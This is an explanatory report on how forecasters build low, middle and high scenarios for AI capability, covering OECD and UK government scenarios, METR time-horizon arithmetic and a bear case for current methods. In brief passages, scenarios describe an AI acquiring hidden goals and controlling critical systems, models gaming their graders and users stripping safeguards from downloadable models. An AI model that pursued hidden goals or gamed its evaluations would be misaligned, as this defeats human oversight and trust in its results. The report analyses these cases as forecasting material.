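# Worst, base and best cases for AI capability: how forecasters build, justify and test them

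## What scenario tiers are and what they describe

Governments, research institutes and investors often describe the future of artificial intelligence (AI) as a short list of cases, from slow progress to fast. Each case describes what AI systems will be able to do by a given date and the assumptions that lead to that outcome. Most lists have a low case in which progress stalls or slows, a middle case in which current trends continue, and a high case in which progress speeds up, often because AI systems take over AI research.

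In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for example, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-term forecasting questions) about the US economy. They asked respondents to consider three cases for the end of 2030 and defined each case with tasks, some of which appear below.

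| Case for 2030 | Software | Research and writing | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | AI handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Robo-taxis drive anywhere a person can |
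| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Research that took years takes months or days | Robots can assist in any home or factory |

A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a human. Respondents had to ignore how widely people would use such systems. They also had to pick the scenario that matched best overall, since progress might be fast in software and slow in robotics.

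All three of these cases assume that AI keeps improving, so a respondent who expected it to stop altogether had to choose "slow", the lowest option. By contrast, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, includes a case in which progress halts at roughly the level of 2025. A case's label therefore means little without the tasks that define it.

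### Scenarios, tiers and forecasts

A scenario describes a possible future and the assumptions that lead to it, usually without giving a probability. A scenario tier is one of a ranked set of scenarios, in this report ordered by how capable AI becomes by a given date. A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of a defined event, or a probability distribution over dates or quantities, and can later be scored against what happens.

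Asked how much freelance software work AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, a scenario writer might describe a future in which companies keep adding computing power, their systems get better at long jobs, and by 2030 those systems can finish almost anything that takes an engineer a working week. This story becomes the middle tier once the writer sets it between a slower one and a faster one. A forecaster would instead assign probabilities. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave the moderate case an average probability of 47.4%, the slow case 38.6% and the rapid case 14.0%.

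A scenario's position in the middle of a set doesn't show that it is likely. The superforecasters gave 45.0% to the slow case and 12.6% to the rapid one, which leaves about 42% for the moderate case. That makes the slow case, the lowest tier, the most probable of the three.

Such probabilities can be scored only if someone eventually decides which case came true. Karger and colleagues asked respondents which case a panel of experts would pick as the best match. A single outcome still reveals little about a forecaster's accuracy, because the rapid case could happen even if 14% was a reasonable estimate. Calibration, the match between stated chances and how often the events happen, can be tested over many questions. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 14% chance should happen about one time in seven. Scenario writers disagree about whether to assign probabilities at all, and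 the OECD's scenarios have none.

Not every set of scenarios forms tiers. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, places its scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. Ranking these scenarios from lowest to highest would require ignoring one of the axes.

### Where the practice comes from

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the written scenario a planning tool in the 1950s. No two countries had fought a thermonuclear war against each other, so he had no past cases from which to estimate chances. He wrote out, step by step, how a crisis might become a war and what might follow, then looked for decisions in that sequence that planners had not thought about.

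Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In the early 1970s, he and his fellow planners pointed out that Shell's managers were expecting cheap, plentiful oil, which depended on exporting countries continuing to raise output even though they had less and less reason to do so. The planners described futures in which the price rose sharply, so when the oil shock came in October 1973, the managers had already thought through something like it. Much of the evidence that this helped Shell comes from the planners' own accounts, but the episode made scenario planning famous. Wack wanted to change what managers took for granted more than he wanted to tell them which future was most likely.

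In investment analysis, by contrast, an analyst builds one model of a company and runs it with pessimistic, central and optimistic assumptions about, say, sales growth and profit margins. The resulting bear, base and bull cases give three values for the same share and differ in degree along a single scale. AI scenario tiers combine causal stories, like those used at RAND and Shell, with a ranking like the one used in finance. The phrase "bull case" for very fast AI progress also comes from finance, and it is problematic.

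### Two meanings of "worst case"

For a shareholder, a higher share price is better, so the bear case is also the worst case. Higher AI capability is not always better. A stall in AI progress is the worst case for an investor in AI companies, or for a patient hoping that AI will speed up the search for a drug. The fastest case may be the worst for an official whose job is to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of human control.

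*AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) scores five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six factors, including capability and security. A high security score means that AI systems act as intended and serious misuse is less common. "Take-Off" scores 5 on capability and 1 on security, because the leading AI system has acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical systems. "Slow Burn" scores 1 on capability and 4 on security, and includes a fall in AI-related markets in 2028. An investor and a security official would disagree about which of these two scenarios is worse.

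Ranking the scenarios from least to most capable does not rank them by harm either. "Open Frontier", another scenario in the British set, scores 1 on capability but only 2 on security, partly because freely downloadable models are hard to monitor and users can remove their safeguards. "Augmented Growth" has the best security score, with middling capability. The authors chose these pairings to create contrasting futures for testing policy, so they are not evidence that fast progress is dangerous.

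In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about global catastrophes, defined as events that kill over a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. The median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI in this high case and roughly 30% in a low case, where progress is slow. These shares don't show how large the total risk is in each case, and no one has a track record of forecasting such events.

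Calling the cases low, middle and high avoids the confusion, as long as those words refer only to how capable AI becomes. A bull case is then a high case, and its effects on people could still be bad.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters can also talk past each other about what is supposed to happen by the date they name. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, separate three stages:

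- A capability exists once any AI system has it, most likely inside the company that developed the system.
- Deployment comes when widely used products or ways of working include that capability.
- Social change begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

Their example is a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. By AGI they mean, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Both predictions can come true. A company could have a system in 2030 that can do an accountant's whole job, but clients would still have to decide whether to trust it, lawmakers would have to settle who pays for its mistakes, and firms would have to rebuild procedures that assume a person at every step. If all that takes fifteen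 years, the major effect on labor would not come until 2045, even though AGI arrived in 2030.

It is unclear how far apart the stages are. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, which found that productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. They also give reasons to doubt that AI will follow the same timeline. Companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a capable enough AI system might help speed up its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is good evidence about deployment but weaker evidence about social change, since millions of people can try a chatbot without any firm reorganizing its work around one.

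Forecasters who assume the same capability tier still disagree about the last stage. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s under the rapid case, and the median AI specialist expected 5.3%. The researchers traced most of the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to beliefs about how fast AI would improve. The phrase "transformative AI" belongs to this last stage because it means AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever its test scores.

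The stage that matters depends on the decision. An AI system that can break into computer networks is a security concern as soon as it exists, even if only one company has it. A ministry planning retraining programs has more time, because it can watch for changes in employment.

### Compute, time horizon and doubling time

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, is one of three quantities that recur in arguments about which tier is most likely. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. If it grew exactly fourfold a year, training a leading model would take 16 times as much compute as training one two years earlier.

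A time horizon expresses an AI system's ability in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The testers find out how long human experts need for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. They then let an AI system try the same tasks and, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

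P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Take a system with a horizon of one hour, and let β be 1 for simplicity. It succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and at 20% of tasks that take four hours. The hour is the human's time and not the machine's, which may finish in minutes or run all night.

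The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds four times in five. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and in the example it is 15 minutes. It is also well suited to forecasts that can be scored. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey in April and May 2026 that asked for the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

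Doubling time is how long the horizon, or another measure, takes to double. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023. The difference compounds. A one-hour horizon that doubles every 196 days reaches roughly 175 hours after four years, about a month of full-time work. If it doubles every 131 days, it reaches about 2,300 hours, more than a working year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and were getting harder to measure.

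Time horizons are most informative about tasks whose results a computer can verify automatically, such as a mathematical proof or a program that comes with tests. They are less informative about open-ended tasks, such as choosing a new research direction, which have no such check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful.

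Ordinary office work falls somewhere between the two kinds, and its horizons look much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the influential charts overstate what AI can do. The charts may instead measure something narrower, performance on tidy tasks with clear goals, while a company's own records also reflect vague instructions and missing context. Either way, a forecaster who extends the benchmark line and one who extends the company's records will place 2030 in different tiers.

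## How the OECD and the UK government build their tiers

In February 2026, the OECD, which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on economic policy, published scenarios for AI in 2030. The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, published its own in June. The OECD described four levels of AI capability and attached numbers to each. The Government Office for Science treated capability as one of six things a government cannot foresee, and looked for combinations of the six that would strain policies.

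### Four scenarios and their analogues

The OECD's work came out of its Expert Group on AI Futures. According to a meeting summary from the OECD (2025), the group planned to explore how AI might evolve before turning to its effects on particular sectors. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine experts and drafted scenarios, which the group then reviewed. Eight of the nine experts work at universities and the ninth at the UK's AI Security Institute. The experts' expectations for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, though all nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

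- In "Progress Stalls", current methods hit hard limits soon after 2025, and nothing as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, comes along to replace them. The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The historical analogue is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound.
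- In "Progress Slows", AI systems can do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, but people still have to define the tasks and review important decisions. The analogue is antibiotic discovery, which flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowed once researchers had used up the easy finds.
- In "Progress Continues", the five years after 2025 bring as much change as the five years before. AI systems carry out many professional projects that would take a person about a month, as long as the work is entirely digital. The analogue is Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power roughly every two years over five decades.
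- In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, partly because AI coding assistants speed up the development of their successors. The analogue is DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020 as new sequencing methods replaced old ones.

The analogues show that each of these shapes has occurred in some technology, but they are weak evidence about AI because the authors picked each one to illustrate a scenario. The aircraft example helps clarify what a stall means. Airliners stopped getting faster, but airlines kept carrying more passengers. Similarly, in the OECD's stall scenario, companies keep building products on existing models, and more people use them.

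### Nine scores for capability

The OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation had already developed indicators for comparing AI and robots with human skills. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human-level performance. Hobbs and colleagues use nine of them to describe the most capable systems in each scenario.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
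|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

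Metacognition here means evaluating one's own reasoning and knowing how confident to be in it. Physical manipulation means handling objects, and robotic intelligence is the broader ability to act independently in a natural environment.

The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and the scale is coarse. In the stall scenario, all nine scores stay at their late-2024 levels, even though the authors assume that time horizons double before the plateau. A single score can also cover very uneven abilities. Leading systems scored 3 for knowledge, learning and memory because they are excellent at retrieving large amounts of information, but they largely lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after release.

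Some steps between tiers are smaller than the names suggest. "Slows" and "continues" have the same scores for language and social interaction and differ by one level on each of the other seven indicators. The step to "accelerates" is larger for social interaction, which rises from 3 to 5.

### How the OECD calculates its time horizons

Hobbs and colleagues also give each scenario a set of time horizons for mid-2030, extrapolated from METR's measurements in seven kinds of task. The horizons for four of the seven appear below, all at 50% success.

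| Task | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month | Over a month |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Driving without human help | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

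In the software row, for example, the starting horizon of 137 minutes doubles only once if progress stalls. That makes a little over four and a half hours, which the row lists as 4 hours. METR's estimate for the leading model had already reached about 12 hours by February 2026.

"Continues" keeps the doubling time at seven months. The OECD's evidence ends in October 2025, about 56 months before mid-2030, which leaves time for eight doublings. Eight doublings multiply 137 minutes by 256, giving about 585 hours, which is 24 days only if a day has 24 hours. The paper's annex on trend extrapolation confirms that it counts 24-hour days, because it equates a month with 43,830 minutes, the length of an average calendar month.

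The days in these scenarios are therefore much longer than working days. Someone working eight hours a day would need 73 days, or about three and a half months of full-time work, to put in 585 hours. The "2 days" in the "slows" scenario equal roughly seven working days.

The annex starts from the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, but gives it as 217 minutes in the text and 137 minutes in the table. The 217 is probably a slip, since 137 minutes is 2 hours and 17 minutes. The published results also fit 137, because eight doublings from 217 minutes would give almost 39 days and push "continues" past the one-month mark.

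In "slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in "accelerates" each takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes seven months, the number of months needed for n doublings is

t(n) = 7 × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)

where r is 1.3 for "slows" and 0.9 for "accelerates".

With r at 1.3, successive doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8, 15.4 and 20 months. The first four take 43 of the 56 months, and the remaining 13 cover a little over half of the fifth. The horizon therefore reaches about 57 hours, or 2.4 days of 24 hours, in line with the published 2 days. If the slowdown did not compound and the doubling time stayed at 9.1 months throughout, the horizon would reach nearly seven days.

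With r at 0.9, the horizon passes one month in early 2029. By mid-2030 the formula gives more than 15 doublings and a horizon of roughly 90,000 hours, or ten years without a break. The formula stops making sense in the second half of 2031, when the horizon becomes infinite, because the doublings together never take more than 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, however many there are. Any constant percentage speed-up leads to an infinite horizon if nothing interrupts it, so this result comes from the assumption and is not evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2031.

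Hobbs and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting no horizon longer than a month, because they expect the measure to stop being useful beyond that point. The cutoff also makes the top two scenarios hard to compare. At the current rate, software horizons reach a month around August 2030, just after the date for which the paper reports 24 days. In "accelerates", they reach a month about 17 months earlier. By mid-2030 the horizon in "accelerates" is more than a hundred times as long as the one at the current rate, but the paper reports the two as "over a month" and "24 days".

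The authors call the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and show how the dates change with other rates. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the capabilities in "accelerates" would arrive in 2027, and at 3% they would arrive in 2034. With no speed-up, they would still arrive by 2037, although the authors caution that limits on energy and other factors could slow progress after 2030. Someone who doubts that AI will accelerate AI research might therefore still expect the same capabilities, but several years later.

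The "continues" scenario is also more optimistic about reliability than its own arithmetic supports. It describes AI systems completing month-long tasks "with high reliability", but the 24 days refer to tasks at which they fail half the time. For 80% success, the starting horizon is 26 minutes, and eight doublings bring it to 111 hours, or just under three working weeks.

The distance between tiers depends on the kind of task. For using a computer, the horizon in "continues" is more than 200 times as long as in "slows". For driving, it is only a little over twice as long, because a doubling takes 20 months and only about three fit in before mid-2030. The driving horizons in "continues" and "accelerates" both round to one day, so a logistics company planning for self-driving trucks would learn little from the difference between those two tiers.

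### Reasons for and against each tier

Hobbs and colleagues list reasons for and against each scenario. In favor of a stall, they point to signs that training larger models on more data already brings smaller gains than developers expected. Training models to reason step by step has kept progress going, but the gains may not carry over from math and coding to other kinds of work. Against a stall, they argue that some useful new algorithms are likely to appear in any five-year period, and that even disappointing methods usually bring small improvements. A complete halt would require several sources of progress to fail at the same time.

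A slowdown requires less, since investors may not keep paying for large increases in compute if the returns shrink. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. However, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The five highest-spending US companies were also expected to invest $736 billion in capital projects in 2025 and 2026. That suggests they expect further scaling to pay off, though they may also need the data centers to serve existing customers.

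For progress to continue, companies must be able to keep scaling. The cited estimates suggest that training runs in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. However, more compute may not be enough if fixing weaknesses such as the lack of continual learning requires new ideas.

The case for acceleration starts from the fact that AI systems already improve some of the algorithms used to build AI. The evidence on how much they help programmers was mixed when the authors wrote. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers took about 20% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Even a large gain in programming might not speed up AI research much if researchers are mainly waiting for compute to run their experiments.

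The same few uncertainties come up under every heading. For example, progress is more likely to continue if training in reasoning generalizes, and more likely to stall if it doesn't. Readers can use the lists to see which findings would favor one tier over another, but not how strongly the existing evidence favors each tier, because the authors don't weigh the reasons against each other.

### When capabilities advance at different rates

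In the four main scenarios, different capabilities keep improving at roughly their current relative speeds, so robots, for example, stay behind language models. Hobbs and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each scenario two variants.

If progress stalls, AI's problem solving rises one level for limited tasks such as coding and math ("AI as a Narrow Tool"), or its metacognition rises one level, which lets it perform simple computer tasks on its own ("Simple AI Agents"). If progress slows, AI may still bring robots that cope with clutter and changing light ("Simple Robots"), or it may analyze a written social situation well but handle a live group conversation badly ("Socially-Limited AI").

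Both variants of "continues" lack some of the main scenario's capabilities. "Forgetful AI" keeps the gains in creativity and metacognition but has weak memory, which also lowers its scores for problem solving and social interaction. "Digital-Only AI" makes no progress on physical tasks. The variants of "accelerates" go further than the main scenario. One, labelled artificial general intelligence, raises the two physical indicators to 5. The other, superintelligence, has seven of its nine scores above 5.

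These variants complicate the ranking of tiers. "Simple Robots" belongs to the lower "slows" tier but scores 3 on both physical indicators, while "Digital-Only AI" belongs to the higher "continues" tier and scores 2 on both. A care home that wants robotic help would therefore be better off in the lower tier, although a software company would be better off in the higher one. The four main scenarios can be ranked only because none of the nine scores falls from one scenario to the next.

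Two variants per scenario cover a small part of what could happen, and Hobbs and colleagues don't claim that the set is exhaustive. They also don't recalculate the time horizons for the variants, so it's unclear how long a task "Forgetful AI" could complete, although weak memory would presumably matter most on long tasks.

### From 32 combinations to five

The British team instead varied the world around AI. Its method dates from 2023, when it wrote the scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. Drawing on more than 70 experts, the team first chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that were very important and very hard to predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It then gave each one an axis between two plausible extremes for 2030.

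Five axes with two extremes each give 32 combinations. To reduce them, the team used morphological analysis, a technique for working out which values of several variables can occur together. It tested each extreme against every extreme on the other axes and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each.

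Checking pairs makes the problem manageable, but it gives each judgment a lot of influence. There are 40 possible pairs of extremes, and ruling out one removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes can still fall either way. If the team decided, for example, that very capable AI could not coexist with low adoption, it would rule out all eight futures with that pairing, regardless of their assumptions about safety or geopolitics. The vote then favored contrast over likelihood, so the final five are not the five most probable futures.

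For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science rewrote the scenarios, made labor displacement a sixth uncertainty separate from adoption, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labor displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
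| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that access is cheap and wide.

### Three capability trajectories

The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In the lowest, shared by "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It writes nearly all code and works as well as a competent assistant on well-defined jobs, but people remain better at open-ended tasks, strategy and negotiation. In the middle trajectory, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does. In the highest, it outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029.

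Much of the difference between these trajectories comes from how far AI automates its own development. In the low one, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. In the middle one, AI automates a large share of that research, but returns diminish because compute and good data run short. In "Take-Off", automated research sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement.

The British trajectories roughly correspond to the OECD's top three scenarios, and none corresponds to the OECD's stall. Even a capability score of 1 means systems "substantially more capable" than those of 2026, and in both low scenarios progress slows only after 2028. A department therefore can't use the British trajectories to test its plans against a plateau at today's level.

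The British scenarios show how different the effects of similar technology could be. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" have the same capability score, and both would fall in a single tier of the OECD's paper. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and unemployment remains stable. In "Transformation Economy", two US companies dominate the market and employers replace workers quickly. Unemployment rises to levels typical of a recession, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and weak consumer demand cancels out almost all of the expected growth.

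The five scenarios leave out some combinations of capability and adoption that could matter. The British team generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it acknowledges that legal, organizational or cultural barriers could prevent this. No scenario combines a capability score of 3 or more with an adoption score below 4. The team also excludes any new action by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against each future. The scenarios are therefore a poor guide to what will happen if the government acts.

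The British scenarios also don't explore capabilities advancing at unusual rates relative to each other. In all three trajectories, AI does best in areas such as software, where results are easy to verify, and robots lag behind. The team describes these differences in words but uses only one capability score, while the OECD uses nine. An official worried about a sudden improvement in robots would have to combine one of the OECD's variants with one of the British narratives.

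Estimating the likelihood of the five scenarios was outside the project's scope. The team argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, and it expects the future to mix elements of several scenarios. However, its general findings include judgments of likelihood, such as that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated". "Open Frontier" has the highest possible score for distribution, so the team apparently considers at least that part of the scenario less likely than the alternatives.

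### The Centre for Future Generations' nine switches

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used the same technique on more combinations. Its researchers started with 25 factors that could shape AI's future and kept nine that were important for policy and as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question. For example, the answer for automated AI research is yes if AI agents can make the whole research and development process at least three times as fast. A developer counts as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

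Nine such switches allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into groups, aiming for about ten. They ultimately presented five scenarios, including a plateau, a world dominated by a few companies, and a rapid take-off driven by self-improving AI.

Exact thresholds make it easier to determine later what happened, but they also create artificial boundaries. A world in which AI makes research 2.9 times as fast is grouped with one in which AI doesn't help at all.

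The researchers discarded some scenarios on debatable assumptions. They ruled out an AI arms race between the US and China without automated AI research because they thought AI would probably not become a high enough national security priority, but governments might start such a race merely because they expect automated research to arrive. The researchers say they omitted other futures, in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy. How often misuse appears in the set therefore doesn't indicate how likely it is. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes the scenarios as chosen "not only for plausibility" but also to provoke thought.

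The Centre's low case, "The Plateau", describes in detail how progress might stall. Developers run out of high-quality text from the internet, and artificial data proves expensive and ineffective. They turn to training by trial and error, in which software grades the model's attempts. But every field needs its own grading program, and the models often learn to get high grades without mastering the task. A trade war and a weak economy also make investors less willing to pay for new data centers. By late 2026 progress has largely leveled off, while smaller and cheaper models spread to phones and laptops.

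In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt, with five times as much compute as anyone has used for a public model. The scenario has two endings. In one, the new system is only slightly better, AI stocks collapse, and people gradually find good uses for the technology they already have. In the other, the attempt succeeds. A competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

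The second ending fits the name "The Plateau" poorly, since capability levels off in 2026 and jumps a year later. Tiers defined by what AI can do in 2030 don't distinguish such a path from steady progress to the same point. Hobbs and colleagues mention the reverse, where AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then stops, but none of their four main scenarios follows that path. The British "Slow Burn" scenario comes closer, with a slowdown that begins only after 2028.

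## The low case: progress stalls or slows

Forecasters give three separate reasons why AI progress might stall or slow. First, AI systems may keep getting better at tasks whose results a computer can check without getting much better at open-ended ones. Second, useful research ideas may become harder to find. Third, governments and AI companies may slow development on purpose. Shortages of compute, power, data or money could also hold AI back, but they mainly affect whether current trends can continue. Someone can accept one of these reasons and reject the others. For instance, some people who want to slow AI down expect extremely fast progress if nobody does.

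### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, sets out the first route in detail. Ruthenis argued that no known way of improving large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, would produce AGI.

Developers improve these models in two main ways. They train larger models to predict larger amounts of text, and Ruthenis expected each generation to bring smaller gains in general usefulness. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and software rewards the right answers. Ruthenis thought this would make models reliable tools for particular kinds of work but would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification".

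Ruthenis believed that people overrate the models' work because they do part of it themselves. A scientist who asks a model for ten research ideas and pursues the only good one has made the hardest judgment, but may credit the model with the discovery. Ruthenis claimed that models, left alone, pick the good idea no more often than chance.

Models also sometimes seemed to fail at tasks very similar to ones they could do, whereas a person who can do one can usually do the other. Ruthenis concluded that models mostly reuse solutions from their training data, along with close variations. That would explain why agents lost track of long jobs, since a job looks less like the training data as its details pile up.

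Ruthenis made a weaker argument about the elaborate software that developers build around models to make them act as agents. Ruthenis wrote that if the models had any real autonomy, the simplest setup of early 2023 would have brought it out. But models can acquire abilities through further training, so failures in 2023 are poor evidence about what later models can do.

Ruthenis expected language models to be useful tools throughout the economy by the 2030s, but did not expect them to become AGI or engineers to be replaced by agents ten times as productive. This is a low case only for current methods, because Ruthenis also expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and thought that by default everyone would die within a year of that.

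### How the predictions have fared

Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions", but expected that it wouldn't.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes what happened next in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the motion of fluids. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) also mentions a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

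Whether AI has "solved" math depends on the meaning of "solved," which Ruthenis didn't define. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Ruthenis had allowed for this outcome, doubting that faster work on conjectures would transform even the "hard" sciences. Still, AI has gone much further in math than Ruthenis expected, which by Ruthenis's own account weakens the rest of the forecast.

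Ruthenis also predicted that reports of AI innovating on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. The mathematical results contradict this, at least in math. Ruthenis expected models to raise productivity mostly as tools in experts' hands. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate comes from the company that sells Claude, and people may still choose which work Claude leads, but Ruthenis did not expect such a fast rise.

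Other predictions are harder to score. Ruthenis thought GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, but didn't say how to measure improvement. The central claim, that current methods won't lead to AGI, extends into the 2030s and is still unresolved.

Skeptics writing in 2026 have tended to make narrower claims, and neither of the following two positions requires progress to stall. Naam argued only that an explosion in AI capability was not imminent, in a September guest post cited in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation but still sees about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

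### Does skill carry over to open-ended work?

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence against the first route. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

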